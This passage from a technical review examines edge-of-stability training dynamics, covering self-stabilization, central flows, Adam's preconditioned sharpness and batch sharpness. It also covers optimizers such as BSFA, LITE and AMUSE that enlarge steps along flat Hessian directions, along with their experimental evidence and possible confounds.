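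Damian and colleagues show that GD stays close to the path of another procedure that lowers the loss while keeping sharpness at or below 2/η. With one unstable eigenvalue, this constraint blocks movement along u and ∇S and leaves the other directions free. With m unstable eigenvalues, they expect it to block roughly the m eigenvectors and up to m(m + 1)/2 directions that change the curvature. For m = 10, that is at most 65 of the 200,000 directions in the earlier ten-class example network. This agrees with the finding that, at the edge of stability, bulk-only updates trained a network as well as full GD.

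The oscillation occurs in the dominant subspace, but the correction it causes is largely in the bulk. In the simplified derivation, ∇S is perpendicular to u and lies in directions with zero curvature, so it is entirely in the bulk. In a real network, ∇S may lie partly along other high-curvature eigenvectors.

### Why sharpness rises under Bulk-SGD

Song and colleagues left open why Bulk-SGD raises sharpness faster than SGD and why Dom-SGD lowers it. Self-stabilization suggests that under Bulk-SGD, the oscillation can't grow without movement along the steep directions, so nothing restrains sharpness. This deduction from the theory needs some care, because simply freezing x would leave the push of ½x²∇S in place.

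In the toy loss c(z) + ½a(z)x², z is the position along the valley floor and a(z) is the valley's steepness. Away from the floor, the top eigenvector tilts from the x-axis towards the direction in which the valley gets steeper, by about a′x/a. Since the gradient along this eigenvector is about ax, the dominant part of the gradient has a component of about a′x² along the floor. The changing steepness contributes only ½a′x² to the full gradient in that direction, so the bulk part must contain about −½a′x², which pushes the opposite way.

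For example, if a = 100, a′ = 10 and x = 0.1 on a floor with no slope, the gradient along the floor is 0.05, and a step against it moves towards flatter ground. This gradient is the sum of a dominant part, 0.10, and a bulk part, −0.05, so Dom-SGD would move towards flatter ground twice as fast as GD, and Bulk-SGD would move towards steeper ground.

The table below shows how each kind of step changes the sharpness, in terms of α and β. The last column gives the change when x has settled at √(2α/β).

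| Part of the step applied | Change in sharpness | Change at the settled oscillation |
|---|---|---|
| Whole gradient | η(α − ½βx²) | 0 |
| Dominant part | −ηβx² | −2ηα |
| Bulk part | η(α + ½βx²) | +2ηα |

The dominant and bulk rows add up to the first row, consistent with the additive relation that Song and colleagues observed. The calculation also fits their small-step SGD runs, where sharpness was still below the threshold, because the result doesn't depend on whether noise or instability displaced the parameters. The calculation assumes one dominant direction, little curvature along the floor and an up-to-date projector, so the factor of two may not hold for networks.

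The reversed push weakens as sharpness rises, because bulk-only steps on this loss keep the product ax nearly constant, so doubling the steepness halves x. The missing feedback has a more lasting effect. Under GD, sharpness above 2/η makes x grow until the push is strong enough to bring sharpness back down. Under full-batch Bulk-GD, crossing 2/η causes no such growth along the first k eigenvectors, so progressive sharpening can continue.

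With k fixed, once λₖ₊₁, the largest curvature left in the bulk, passes 2/η, the parameters should start to oscillate along its eigenvector. Training might not diverge, since self-stabilization could in principle hold λₖ₊₁ near the threshold. But by then the curvature along the top k directions may be so high that even small errors in the projector could cause instability.

Zakarin and Singh found that the 21 leading eigenvalues climbed steadily under Bulk-SGD with k = 20, which supports the idea that the dominant part of the update restrains curvature. This is weaker evidence about what triggers the instability, because they don't report how the 21st eigenvalue compares with 2/η when the loss diverges. If self-stabilization still worked in the bulk, that eigenvalue should level off near 2/η.

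The theory also fits the finding that removing twenty directions does more harm than removing one. When twenty are removed, the feedback starts only at the 21st direction instead of the second.

### The average path through the oscillation

The two-variable equations become hard to follow when several eigenvalues are unstable, because the oscillations interact and can be chaotic. Cohen, Damian and colleagues avoid this problem by describing only the average path, which they call a central flow. Over a few steps, x averages to zero but x² doesn't. With one eigenvalue at the threshold, the average path w(t) follows

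dw/dt = −η(∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)), with σ² = 2α/β

The quantity σ² is the mean of x², and it takes the value at which the oscillation exactly cancels progressive sharpening. This value matches the settled value from the two-variable equations. Below the threshold, σ² is zero and the path follows ordinary gradient flow. With several unstable eigenvalues, a matrix of variances and covariances replaces σ².

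They tested the central flow on six kinds of network, including convolutional networks, transformers and Mamba, a more recent sequence model. The tasks were a subset of CIFAR-10 and a synthetic sorting problem. In a vision transformer trained with η = 0.01, one eigenvalue reached the threshold at about step 2,900 and another at about step 3,600. The central flow stayed close to GD's parameters through both crossings, while gradient flow drifted away. The central flow also predicted the average size of the oscillation in each unstable direction and the smoothed loss curve.

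This strongly supports the mechanism, because the flow has no constants fitted to the run. The flow is less accurate at large learning rates, after very large spikes, and in networks whose activation functions have kinks. It tends to be more accurate for squared error than for cross-entropy. The derivation is informal and doesn't cover mini-batches or momentum.

The loss always falls along the central flow, even while the measured loss oscillates. But it falls more slowly than it would under gradient flow from the same point, because the restraint cancels the part of the downhill movement that would raise sharpness. With one unstable eigenvalue, the fraction of speed lost is the squared cosine of the angle between −∇L and ∇S. A cosine of 0.3 reduces the speed by 9%, and 0.7 reduces it by about half. For plain GD with a fixed η, the immediate effect of dominant motion is therefore to slow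 training. This may be one reason Bulk-SGD sometimes reaches a lower training loss than SGD.

A larger learning rate η speeds up movement along the central flow but lowers the sharpness limit of 2/η, which shrinks the region GD can move through. In the full-batch experiments, the gain in speed usually outweighed this restriction.

### Flatter regions allow larger steps

For optimizers that adjust their own step size, dominant motion can speed up training in the long run. Cohen, Damian and colleagues show this first for Scalar RMSProp, a simplified optimizer that divides η by a running average of the gradient's size. At the edge of stability, strong oscillation makes the gradient larger, which shortens the steps. When the oscillation weakens, the steps lengthen again. On average, the step size settles at 2/S, the largest stable value at the current sharpness S. The optimizer reaches this value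 without computing any curvature.

The sharpness of the region now determines the average step length. If oscillation moves the network to a region with half the sharpness, the steps become twice as long. The nominal learning rate η now affects the average step indirectly, because a larger η makes the oscillation push the network more strongly towards flatter regions.

To measure the benefit, they ran the central flow with and without its sharpness term, keeping the 2/S rule in both. Without the term, the loss fell faster at first but more slowly later, because the path led into sharper regions where the steps had to be short. The version with the term also did better for RMSProp, which has a separate step size for each parameter and is equivalent to Adam without momentum. They call this effect "acceleration via regularization".

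An earlier experiment with plain GD supports the same conclusion. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues reset the step size to 1/S at every step, the textbook choice for a quadratic. GD trained much faster with a fixed step size based on the initial sharpness, even though the loss often rose. The adaptive rule kept the run stable by shortening the steps as sharpness grew, so oscillation never limited the sharpness.

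If this account is right, the claim that the dominant part governs stability and the bulk part governs speed holds best over short stretches of training. In the sweep on the small transformer, changing the dominant learning rate hardly affected speed. But the sweep used SGD with a fixed η and ended within a few thousand steps, so it couldn't have detected a benefit that depends on step sizes adapting to curvature. The evidence for that benefit comes from simulated flows on small networks without batch noise.

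RMSProp can also give steep and flat directions different step sizes, but only if those directions line up with individual parameters. Cohen, Damian and colleagues show that, for large η, its step sizes tend towards the stable ones with the largest harmonic mean. On the quadratic with curvatures 1000 and 1, these are 0.002 along x and 2 along y, which are the stability limits for each direction separately. If we rotate the quadratic by 45 degrees, so that each parameter contributes equally to both directions, both step sizes become 0.002, and the flat direction gets no larger a step size than the steep one.

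### Adam has its own steep directions

The loss Hessian alone doesn't determine when Adam becomes unstable. Let P be the diagonal matrix of the recent gradient sizes by which Adam divides each parameter's step. If we stretch each coordinate by the square root of its entry in P, the update becomes ordinary GD with momentum, and the curvature it meets is that of the preconditioned Hessian,

P^(−1/2) H P^(−1/2)

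*Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (2022) shows that under full-batch Adam the largest eigenvalue of this matrix typically rises and then settles at

(2/η) · (1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁)

where β₁ is Adam's momentum setting. For the common value of 0.9, the threshold is 38/η, which is 19 times higher than without momentum. The sharpness of the ordinary Hessian usually keeps rising, because Adam can compensate for steeper ground by increasing P.

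This is compatible with the idea that adaptive optimizers steer towards flatter regions. In the central-flow analysis, oscillation keeps curvature lower than it would otherwise be, but curvature can still rise over the run. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) proposes that this combination of high thresholds and rising raw sharpness helps explain why Adam is so robust. Its model of Adam includes momentum, which the central flows leave out.

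The dominant subspace of the ordinary Hessian may therefore miss the directions in which Adam is unstable. Suppose again that the curvatures are 1,000 along x and 1 along y, and that recent gradients have sizes of 1 along x and 0.0001 along y. The preconditioned curvatures are then 1,000 along x and 10,000 along y. With η = 0.005 and β₁ = 0.9, the stability threshold is 7,600, so Adam is stable along x and unstable along y. Damping the updates along the ordinary Hessian's dominant direction would slow progress along x without fixing the instability along y.

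Song et al. and Marjankowska et al. both compared Adam's updates with the steepest directions of the ordinary Hessian and found low alignment. We can't determine from those measurements whether Adam was oscillating along the steepest directions of its preconditioned Hessian. A projection experiment designed for Adam would need to find those directions and split each update in the stretched coordinates, because directions that are perpendicular there are generally not perpendicular in the original coordinates.

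### The edge of stability with mini-batches

Under SGD, sharpness often stops rising well below 2/η, and smaller batches make it stop lower. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found a different quantity that does settle at 2/η. They call it batch sharpness:

E[g_Bᵀ H_B g_B] / E[‖g_B‖²]

Here g_B and H_B are the gradient and Hessian of the loss on one batch, and E is the average over batches. The quantity measures the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's gradient.

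Batches differ in curvature as well as in gradient, and this makes batch sharpness higher than ordinary sharpness. Suppose half the batches have curvature 300 along x, half have curvature 100, and all have their minimum at x = 0. The full-dataset curvature is 200. The batches with higher curvature produce larger gradients, so they get more weight in the average, and batch sharpness is 280.

Andreyev and Beneventano trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a ResNet-14 on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images. Batch sharpness rose to about 2/η and stayed near that value across a range of step sizes and batch sizes. Ordinary sharpness stopped rising at the same time, at a level that depended on the batch size and the earlier course of training. Raising η or shrinking the batches during a run made the loss spike, even though ordinary sharpness was below both the old and new thresholds.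 This is good evidence that ordinary sharpness didn't determine the limit of stability.

They also distinguish oscillation caused by noise from oscillation caused by curvature. Noise makes the parameters oscillate even on a quadratic with low curvature, and a somewhat larger η only makes the oscillation larger. When curvature causes the oscillation, a larger η sends the parameters to another region of the landscape. In their experiments, this happened only once batch sharpness had reached 2/η.

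This distinction helps interpret the small-step SGD runs by Song and colleagues, in which alignment was near 1 while sharpness was still rising. Ordinary sharpness stops rising once batch sharpness reaches 2/η, so these runs were probably not at the stochastic edge, and batch noise is still the likelier cause of their alignment. For Bulk-SGD, the condition λₖ₊₁ < 2/η is probably too weak with small batches, because the loss on a single batch can have much higher curvature than the loss on the full dataset.

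Models that treat SGD as GD plus random gradient noise don't capture this effect. Andreyev and Beneventano found that sharpness stopped well below 2/η under SGD with batches of 16, but not when they added Gaussian noise to full-batch gradients. Noise kept sharpness well below 2/η only when it came from reweighting the training examples, which also changes the curvature from step to step. The noisy quadratics of the previous section can therefore explain alignment but can't be relied on to predict the exact stability limit of SGD.

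Andreyev and Beneventano's mathematical results are less complete than their measurements. When batch sharpness exceeds 2/η, the average step raises the loss on the batch that produced it, but training need not diverge. In the example with curvatures 300 and 100, batch sharpness exceeds 2/η when η is above about 0.0071, but the mean squared displacement grows only when η is above 0.008. Both thresholds are below the full-batch limit of 0.01. Their experiments cover image classification, mostly with fixed learning rates, and don't include momentum or Adam. They also left open what determines the level at which ordinary sharpness levels off. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) proposes a mechanism that keeps it below 2/η.

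### Muon and other measures of length

Ordinary sharpness is the largest value of dᵀHd over all directions d of length 1. This measure suits GD, which limits the ordinary length of its steps. Muon works on whole weight matrices and makes all the singular values of an update roughly equal, so the largest singular value is a more natural measure of its updates' length. An orthogonal 1,000 × 1,000 update has length 1 by that measure and about 32 by the ordinary one, and it can include many steep and flat directions at once.

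*Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Operates at the Edge of Stability* (Islamov, Crawshaw and colleagues, 2026) defines a generalized sharpness for any such measure of length. The methods it covers include spectral GD, which is closely related to Muon. In its neural network experiments, this sharpness rose during training and then oscillated around or above 2/η. Progressive sharpening and the edge of stability therefore seem to extend well beyond plain GD, provided the measure of curvature matches the optimizer.

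In *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability*, Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues (2026) treated Muon as another version of Adam, deriving the rescaling implicit in its updates and measuring the corresponding preconditioned sharpness on CIFAR-10. Muon trained stably above the threshold that limits Adam and RMSProp, and its exact stability boundary remains unknown. Without knowing that boundary, researchers can't say with confidence which directions are dominant for Muon, or how many of them an optimizer would have to damp to allow larger steps in the rest.

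## Optimizers that speed up the flat directions

If the bulk part of each update determines how fast a network trains, an optimizer that takes larger steps in the bulk should reach a given loss sooner. Several groups have built such optimizers and used them to test this claim on much larger networks than those in the removal and rescaling experiments. These tests are less direct because the optimizers estimate the steep directions from recent updates or gradients instead of computing Hessian eigenvectors. A speedup therefore supports the claim only to the extent that the estimated directions match the Hessian's steep directions.

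### BSFA

Zhou and colleagues turned their sweep over α and γ into an add-on for existing optimizers, the Bulk-Space-Filtration-Accelerator (BSFA). The base optimizer computes its update vₜ as usual, including any momentum. BSFA then rescales the two parts of that update:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + (αPₖ + γ(I − Pₖ))vₜ

Typical settings are α = 0.5 and γ = 4. BSFA recomputes Pₖ every ten steps and doesn't change the base optimizer's running averages.

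The first version used the Lanczos method to estimate the eigenvectors. One estimate for ResNet18 took 162.1 seconds, using only 5,000 images. Training on CIFAR-10 for 50 epochs with batches of 1,024 takes about 2,450 steps, so estimating the eigenvectors every ten steps would take about 11 hours in total.

The faster version keeps a list of the last l updates and applies principal component analysis (PCA) to them. The first k principal components replace the Hessian eigenvectors in Pₖ. No extra pass through the network is necessary. On the small SST2 transformer, the time per estimate fell from 10.28 to 0.12 seconds, a cut of 98.8%. (The paper's main text prints 99.84%, which is the figure for a small vision transformer, where the time fell from 2,002 to 3.27 seconds.)

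### Why recent updates can reveal steep directions

PCA sees only how the updates vary, so it can find steep directions only if the updates vary most along them. Zhou and colleagues prove that this happens for full-batch GD on a quadratic under certain conditions. The k dominant eigenvalues must be distinct, all the bulk eigenvalues must equal a single value λ_tail, and the step size must satisfy

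ηλₖ > 1, 0 < ηλ_tail < 1 and η(λₖ + λ_tail) > 2

Each step multiplies the gradient along uᵢ by 1 − ηλᵢ. The first condition makes this factor negative in the dominant directions, so the gradient there flips sign at every step. The last condition makes the factor larger in magnitude in every dominant direction than in any bulk direction. The bulk part of the gradient therefore shrinks relative to the dominant part, and the leading k principal components converge to the dominant subspace.

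These conditions are narrow. GD also diverges unless every eigenvalue is below the stability threshold, so all k dominant eigenvalues must lie within λ_tail of it. With η = 0.01 and λ_tail = 1, they must all be between 199 and 200. Even then, the separation is slow. At a dominant curvature of 199.5, the bulk part takes about 200 steps to shrink by a factor of e relative to the dominant part. The proposition is best read as describing the edge of stability, where the oscillation persists.

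Batch noise is another reason PCA works. If the noise variance along a direction of a quadratic is σ², the variance of the batch gradient along it settles at 2σ²/(2 − ηλ). This is σ² in a flat direction, 2σ² when ηλ = 1, and 20σ² when ηλ = 1.9. Far from the threshold, steep directions therefore stand out mainly because the noise itself is stronger there, as earlier measurements found, and oscillation adds little.

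The method worked well on the SST2 transformer. The last 30 gradients varied far more in the dominant subspace than in the bulk. With k = 2, the PCA subspace contained almost all of the leading Hessian eigenvector and, on average, nearly all of the second. Training with α = 0 and γ = 1 produced almost the same loss curve for both estimators.

The estimate is harder to justify in the larger runs, which used k = 50 and l = 60. Sixty updates span at most 60 dimensions, so a 50-dimensional subspace estimated from them contains most of their variation, whatever its source. BSFA then halves the part of a new update that lies in this subspace and scales up the rest. Momentum also makes the oscillation that the proposition relies on harder to detect, because components that flip sign mostly cancel. Zhou and colleagues did not compare these estimates with Hessian eigenvectors, so it is unknown how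 well the two match in the larger models.

### One estimate for each block

PCA on the whole parameter vector needs too much memory for a large model, so Zhou and colleagues divide the parameters into blocks, such as individual weight matrices, and run a separate PCA in each. The combined projector ignores curvature between blocks, which they justify by citing evidence that the Hessians of neural networks are approximately block-diagonal. In language models, they use only the base optimizer for the input and output layers.

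Each block gets the same number of dominant directions, although blocks differ greatly in size. In the 72-million-parameter LLaMA model, 50 directions make up 12% of the dimensions in a normalization layer with 410 weights, but only 0.03% in a 410 × 410 weight matrix.

### Speedups and costs of BSFA

The table compares BSFA with its baselines at the end of short and long runs. The experiments on the two convolutional networks used Lanczos estimates and SGD with momentum. For the other three models, the baseline was AdamW, and BSFA ran on top of Adam-Mini, a version of Adam that uses less memory. Zhou and colleagues found Adam-Mini slightly worse than AdamW, so switching to it doesn't explain the gains.

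| Model and dataset | Short and long runs | Measure | Baseline, short run | BSFA, short run | Baseline, long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 50 and 200 epochs | test accuracy | 88.80% | 92.16% | 91.89% |
| DenseNet121, CIFAR-100 | 50 and 200 epochs | test accuracy | 67.57% | 72.38% | 71.90% |
| ViT-Small, ImageNet | 45 and 90 epochs | top-1 accuracy | 68.38% | 69.29% | 69.31% |
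| LLaMA-72M, WikiText-103 | 50,000 and 100,000 steps | validation loss | 2.77 | 2.49 | 2.54 |
| LLaMA-134M, OpenWebText | 50,000 and 100,000 steps | validation loss | 3.036 | 2.965 | 2.965 |

BSFA needed a quarter of the epochs for the convolutional networks and half the steps for the transformers. With γ = 4, the learning rates in the bulk add up to about the same total over a quarter of the epochs as over the full baseline run, so we would expect a fourfold speedup if only distance along the flat directions mattered. On LLaMA-72M, γ = 4 gave only a twofold speedup, so either something besides the bulk step size must limit progress there or the estimated bulk must leave out some useful directions.

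BSFA's speedup is smaller in time than in steps because each step takes longer. Step time rose by 9% for LLaMA-72M, 14% for LLaMA-134M and 18% for ViT-Small, so the twofold speedup in steps becomes 1.7 to 1.8 in time. For LLaMA-72M, 50,000 BSFA steps took 5.86 hours, compared with 10.72 hours for 100,000 AdamW steps. For the convolutional networks, the Lanczos estimates would use up much or all of the time saved.

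BSFA also raised peak memory on LLaMA-72M from 10.2 to 18.2 GB per GPU. AdamW could use the extra memory to process more examples at once, which cut its time to 9.32 hours, but BSFA was still about 1.6 times as fast. Storing BSFA's past updates and projector in 4 bits reduced its peak memory to 11.5 GB. This version reached a loss of 2.54 after 50,000 steps, the same loss AdamW reached after 100,000.

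Applying BSFA to only the attention blocks or only the feed-forward blocks of LLaMA-72M made training diverge. Applying it to only the normalization layers made training no faster than AdamW, but there were no large loss spikes. Applying it to the normalization layers and either the attention or the feed-forward blocks made training almost as fast as using BSFA everywhere.

The normalization layers therefore matter for stability, and the large weight matrices matter for speed. This may be because faster movement in the matrices raises curvature in the normalization layers, causing undamped steps there to overshoot. The experiment can't confirm this, because BSFA both damps one part of the normalization update and amplifies the rest. Running those layers with α = 0.5 and γ = 1 would separate the two effects.

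### Equal-sized steps in Muon and SOAP

Zhu and colleagues started from Muon and SOAP instead of AdamW, which is no longer the strongest baseline for language models. Muon and SOAP treat each weight matrix as a whole and usually train faster.

If the momentum for a weight matrix has the singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, Muon uses UVᵀ as the update. This discards the singular values in Σ, which measure the momentum's strength along each pair of singular directions. The update therefore has unit magnitude along every singular direction (*Delving into Muon and Beyond*, 2026). The size of the whole step also no longer depends on the size of the gradient (*Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer*, 2026).

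SOAP uses statistics of past gradients to even out its steps. It rotates each gradient matrix into a basis computed from those gradients and runs Adam there, dividing each entry by its typical recent size. In a 130-million-parameter LLaMA model, Zhu and colleagues found that the rows and columns of SOAP's rotated update all had nearly the same length, unlike those of the raw momentum.

Taking equal-sized steps in every direction favours flat directions more than GD does, because GD takes its largest steps where the gradient is largest. The measurements in *AMUSE* fit this. In three small networks, a much smaller share of Muon's updates than of AdamW's lay in the dominant subspace, and orthogonalizing the momentum caused this reduction.

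In a language model with 124 million parameters, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Muon Outperforms Adam*, compared single steps of the two optimizers at equal validation loss. For an update Z, which the optimizer subtracts from the parameters, the loss falls by approximately

⟨g, Z⟩ − ½⟨Z, HZ⟩

The updates had similar lengths, and the first term was about the same for both. But the curvature along the update, ⟨Z, HZ⟩/‖Z‖², was on average 1.76 times as high for Adam, so the second term cancelled more of Adam's progress.

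This seems to attribute Muon's advantage to losing less in steep directions rather than progressing faster in flat ones, but it doesn't rule out the latter, because the first-order term sums the slope over all directions. If more of Adam's term comes from steep directions, where later steps undo much of the gain, the two optimizers can have equal first-order terms and still differ in lasting progress. Splitting ⟨g, Z⟩ into its dominant and bulk parts would show whether this is the case.

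Equal-sized steps still force a trade-off between fast progress along flat directions and low loss along steep ones. On the quadratic with curvatures 1000 and 1, suppose every step moves each coordinate by 0.01 towards zero. The flat coordinate takes 100 steps to get from 1 to 0. The steep coordinate at best jumps between 0.005 and −0.005, which adds 0.0125 to the loss. Doubling both step sizes halves the flat coordinate's travel time but raises the added loss to 0.05, while doubling only the flat step also halves the time and leaves the steep coordinate's added loss at 0.0125.

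### LITE

LITE, the method of Zhu and colleagues, enlarges such updates only along flat directions. It identifies these directions using the momentum matrix's singular values, which Muon discards. Directions with large singular values count as steep, and the rest count as flat.

The reasoning is that averages of GᵀG, where G is the gradient matrix, approximate the Gauss-Newton part of the Hessian. Zhu and colleagues checked this in a 120-million-parameter LLaMA model. For each weight matrix in one layer, they computed the top 200 eigenvectors of its Hessian block and measured how much of their span lay in a space built from the gradient's top 50 or 100 right singular vectors. Coverage was good throughout training, but less consistent with the left singular vectors.

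That space is very large, so high coverage is weaker evidence than it seems. In a 768 × 768 matrix, 100 right singular vectors define a space of 76,800 dimensions, or 13% of the block. Even a random 200-dimensional subspace would get a coverage score of about 0.36 out of 1. The check supports the claim that LITE's steep set contains the steepest directions, but the set must also contain many flat ones. This error is safer than the reverse, since a flat direction in the steep set keeps its ordinary step.

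Computing singular vectors at every step would be slow, so LITE uses the same fast iteration that Muon uses to set singular values to 1. This operation, written N here, turns positive singular values into 1 and, if the matrix has the form U diag(a)Vᵀ with some negative a, turns those entries into −1. With M the momentum and τ a threshold, LITE computes

T = ½N(M) + ½N(M/τ − N(M))

A singular value σ becomes σ/τ − 1 inside the second N, and this value is positive if σ is above τ and negative if it is below. Averaging the output of the second N with N(M) therefore gives 1 for the steep directions and 0 for the flat ones, and P = TᵀT projects onto the steep directions. LITE raises or lowers τ by about 5% after each step to keep the share of steep directions near its target, usually 10%.

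The Muon version of LITE then uses the update

(O + β₁O_G)P + χ(O + β₂O_G)(I − P)

Here O is the orthogonalized momentum and O_G the orthogonalized gradient of the current batch. The factor χ multiplies the learning rate in the flat directions. Zhu and colleagues set χ to 2 for the matrices that Muon trained and to 4 for the remaining parameters, which AdamW trained. They raised χ gradually and let it decay later in training. They set the damping coefficients to β₁ = −0.25 and β₂ = 1.

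The name "damping" comes from treating training as the motion of a particle with friction. The difference between successive gradients is about the Hessian times the last step, so extra weight on the newest gradient acts like friction proportional to curvature. Where curvature is negative, as it is in many bulk directions, this friction changes sign and speeds the particle up.

But β₂ also makes the flat steps longer. Since O and O_G have the same length within the flat subspace, their sum is between 1.4 and 2 times as long as either one, depending on how closely they align. With χ = 2, the flat step is about 2.8 to 4 times as long as Muon's. The damping term is therefore not a separate mechanism from a higher learning rate, at least in this implementation.

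Zhu and colleagues also extended the river-valley theory to rivers with many dimensions, which the original theorems did not cover. For training in continuous time without batch noise, they prove that the parameters approach the river and then follow it, and that raising χ and β₂ lowers an upper bound on the average squared gradient along it. The proof assumes that the optimizer's rescaling and the Hessian share eigenvectors in the steep subspace.

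### LITE at different sizes

On a LLaMA model with 250 million parameters, LITE lowered Muon's final validation loss from 2.109 to 2.078. Across four random seeds, the loss averaged 2.1098 without LITE and 2.0792 with it, with standard deviations below 0.001, so variation between seeds can't explain the difference.

Zhu and colleagues chose the settings on this model and reused them for models with 130 million, 500 million and 1.3 billion parameters. LITE finished with a lower loss than Muon at every size. These runs used about 40 to 80 training tokens per parameter, and LITE kept its advantage in longer runs with 100 and 200. LITE also improved SOAP, and it improved Muon on a mixture-of-experts model that uses 297 million of its 1 billion parameters for each token.

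At 1.3 billion parameters, average accuracy on eight standard tests rose from 43.4% to 45.5%. About half of that gain came from BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, where accuracy rose from 52.5% to 60.5%. The lower loss is more reliable evidence of faster training than these scores.

LITE needs two extra orthogonalizations per step but stores no additional copies of the parameters. Steps took 3.3% longer at 250 million parameters, 2.0% at 500 million and about 1.5% at 1.3 billion. The percentage slowdown shrinks because computing the gradient takes a larger share of each step in larger runs.

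LITE also gives some evidence about how far down the spectrum the useful directions lie, which the removal experiments did not settle. It leaves a tenth of all directions at roughly their ordinary step size and still trains faster. When Zhu and colleagues raised that share to a fifth, the loss rose only from 2.078 to 2.082. If the singular values rank curvature even roughly, most of the benefit comes from very flat directions.

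### Scaling coordinates or whole blocks

*Improving Generalization and Convergence by Enhancing Implicit Regularization* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced IRE, an earlier method that divides the parameters more coarsely. As Zhou and colleagues describe it, IRE estimates the curvature of each parameter separately and enlarges the steps for the flatter ones. IRE fails to separate steep from flat directions when each direction mixes many parameters, as on the rotated quadratic where RMSProp fails.

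Some of the same researchers later proposed block-wise learning rates in *The Sharpness Disparity Principle in Transformers for Accelerating Language Model Pre-Training* (2025). Average sharpness differs between types of transformer block, so the method keeps the sharpest ones, such as normalization layers, at the base learning rate and gives flatter blocks a higher one.

Zhu and colleagues tested block-wise learning rates on their 250-million-parameter model. Mingze Wang is an author of all three papers, so this was not an independent comparison. The best setting raised only the embedding layer's rate, to four times the base rate, and lowered the loss from 2.129 to 2.121 with AdamW and from 2.109 to 2.105 with Muon. Also raising the rates of the attention and feed-forward blocks gave worse results with both optimizers. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a block-wide increase also amplifies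 the steep directions inside each block.

IRE and BSFA required too much memory to include in the comparison. IRE needed more than 31 GB of additional memory at this size, and BSFA ran out of memory because it stores about 60 past updates.

### Repeating the rescaling with Muon

*AMUSE* replicates the original rescaling experiment on a small scale. It comes from a different group than BSFA, though two of its authors, Song and Yun, also worked on the Bulk-SGD experiments. The experiment used Muon to train on 5,000 MNIST digits, 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and 1,000 SST2 sentences, and began scaling the two parts of each update at step 500, using exact Hessian eigenvectors. On all three datasets, a larger α made training less stable and a larger γ made it faster, so the division of roles isn't limited to SGD or to one dataset.

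The optimizer that *AMUSE* proposes works on the steep directions instead. It keeps a running average of the parameters and computes gradients at points increasingly close to that average. Averaging cancels much of the oscillation along the steep directions, so less of the gradient lies in them when Muon orthogonalizes it. This matters because Muon gives even a weak component a full-sized step.

The optimizer reached Muon's final performance in 1.51 times fewer steps on a 720-million-parameter LLaMA model, and in 1.34 times fewer on ImageNet with ResNet-50. It also had lower validation perplexity than Muon at 1.3 billion parameters. Reducing oscillation can evidently save steps too, although part of the saving may come from omitting learning-rate decay. Adding either parameter averaging or a decay phase improved constant-rate Muon, but it still performed worse than this optimizer.

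### Other explanations for the speedups

Learning-rate searches suggest that BSFA and LITE do more than correct a learning rate that was too low. Faster training alone doesn't show that the flat directions are responsible, because both methods lengthen most of the update and so could act like a higher learning rate. For LLaMA-134M, Zhou and colleagues tried AdamW at peak rates up to three times the best one, and none of the higher rates improved the results.

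The block-wise experiment happens to be a close control for LITE. Its final losses can be compared with those from Zhu and colleagues' other tests on the same model.

| Change to Muon on the 250-million-parameter model | Final validation loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.109 |
| Best retuning of momentum and weight decay | 2.104 |
| Block-wise rates: embedding ×4, attention and feed-forward ×2 | 2.212 |
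| LITE with higher learning rates only: ×2 in Muon's flat directions, ×4 in AdamW's | 2.088 |
| Extra damping of 1 in all directions | 2.129 |
| Extra damping of 1 in flat directions only | 2.097 |
| Full LITE | 2.078 |

Doubling the learning rate for entire attention and feed-forward matrices raised the loss by 0.103. Doubling it for about 90% of the directions in those matrices lowered the loss by 0.021. Changing the damping also hurt when applied everywhere and helped when applied only to flat directions. These comparisons are the best evidence at this scale that selecting directions matters. The learning-rate comparison isn't exact because LITE raises χ gradually, so some of the harm from block-wise rates may come from applying the increase earlier. A run that applies LITE's χ schedule to every direction would remove this difference in timing.

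Extra tuning is a more serious concern for BSFA. Zhou and colleagues tuned AdamW's learning rate with four or five trials, then kept that rate for BSFA and tried 9 to 12 combinations of α and γ. For the convolutional networks, they call the SGD baseline well tuned but give no search range. Extra tuning alone is unlikely to halve the number of steps, but it could account for some of the difference. LITE's search used at most nine runs at one model size, and its settings worked at other sizes without further tuning. A comparable search over Muon's momentum and weight decay gained 0.005, compared with 0.031 for LITE.

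BSFA's language-model experiments compare it with AdamW, so they don't show whether adding it to Muon would help, since Muon's updates already lie more in the bulk. The LLaMA-72M result comes from WikiText-103, a small dataset of about 103 million tokens that the 50,000-step run goes through roughly 17 times. In the OpenWebText run, which is closer to ordinary language-model training, BSFA matched the longer AdamW run but didn't beat it.

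The weakest part of this explanation is the match between LITE's flat directions and the Hessian's. LITE ranks directions by the size of the momentum, which can be large because of a steady slope as well as high curvature. *GradPower* (2025), another method for faster language-model training, defines flat directions as those with small stochastic gradients and notes that this differs from the usual definition by Hessian eigenvalues. LITE may therefore work partly by strengthening weak gradient signals, regardless of curvature.

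To test this, researchers could amplify all but a random tenth of the directions, or all but the tenth with the highest measured curvature. If curvature is what matters, the random choice should do about as badly as raising the learning rate everywhere, and the choice by curvature should do at least as well as LITE. A similar test would replace BSFA's leading principal components with random past updates from its list. The ablations of BSFA and LITE vary the scaling, the number of steep directions and the blocks involved, but not the rule for choosing directions.

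The remaining gap in the evidence is scale. The BSFA experiments stop at 134 million parameters, and the LITE and *AMUSE* experiments stop at 1.3 billion. Muon has been used to train much larger models, including Kimi K2, but those runs used equal-sized steps rather than larger steps in flat directions. Raising γ or χ also brings the steepest directions in the estimated bulk closer to instability, so a setting that is safe at 250 million parameters could fail in a longer or larger run if curvature in those directions rises further.
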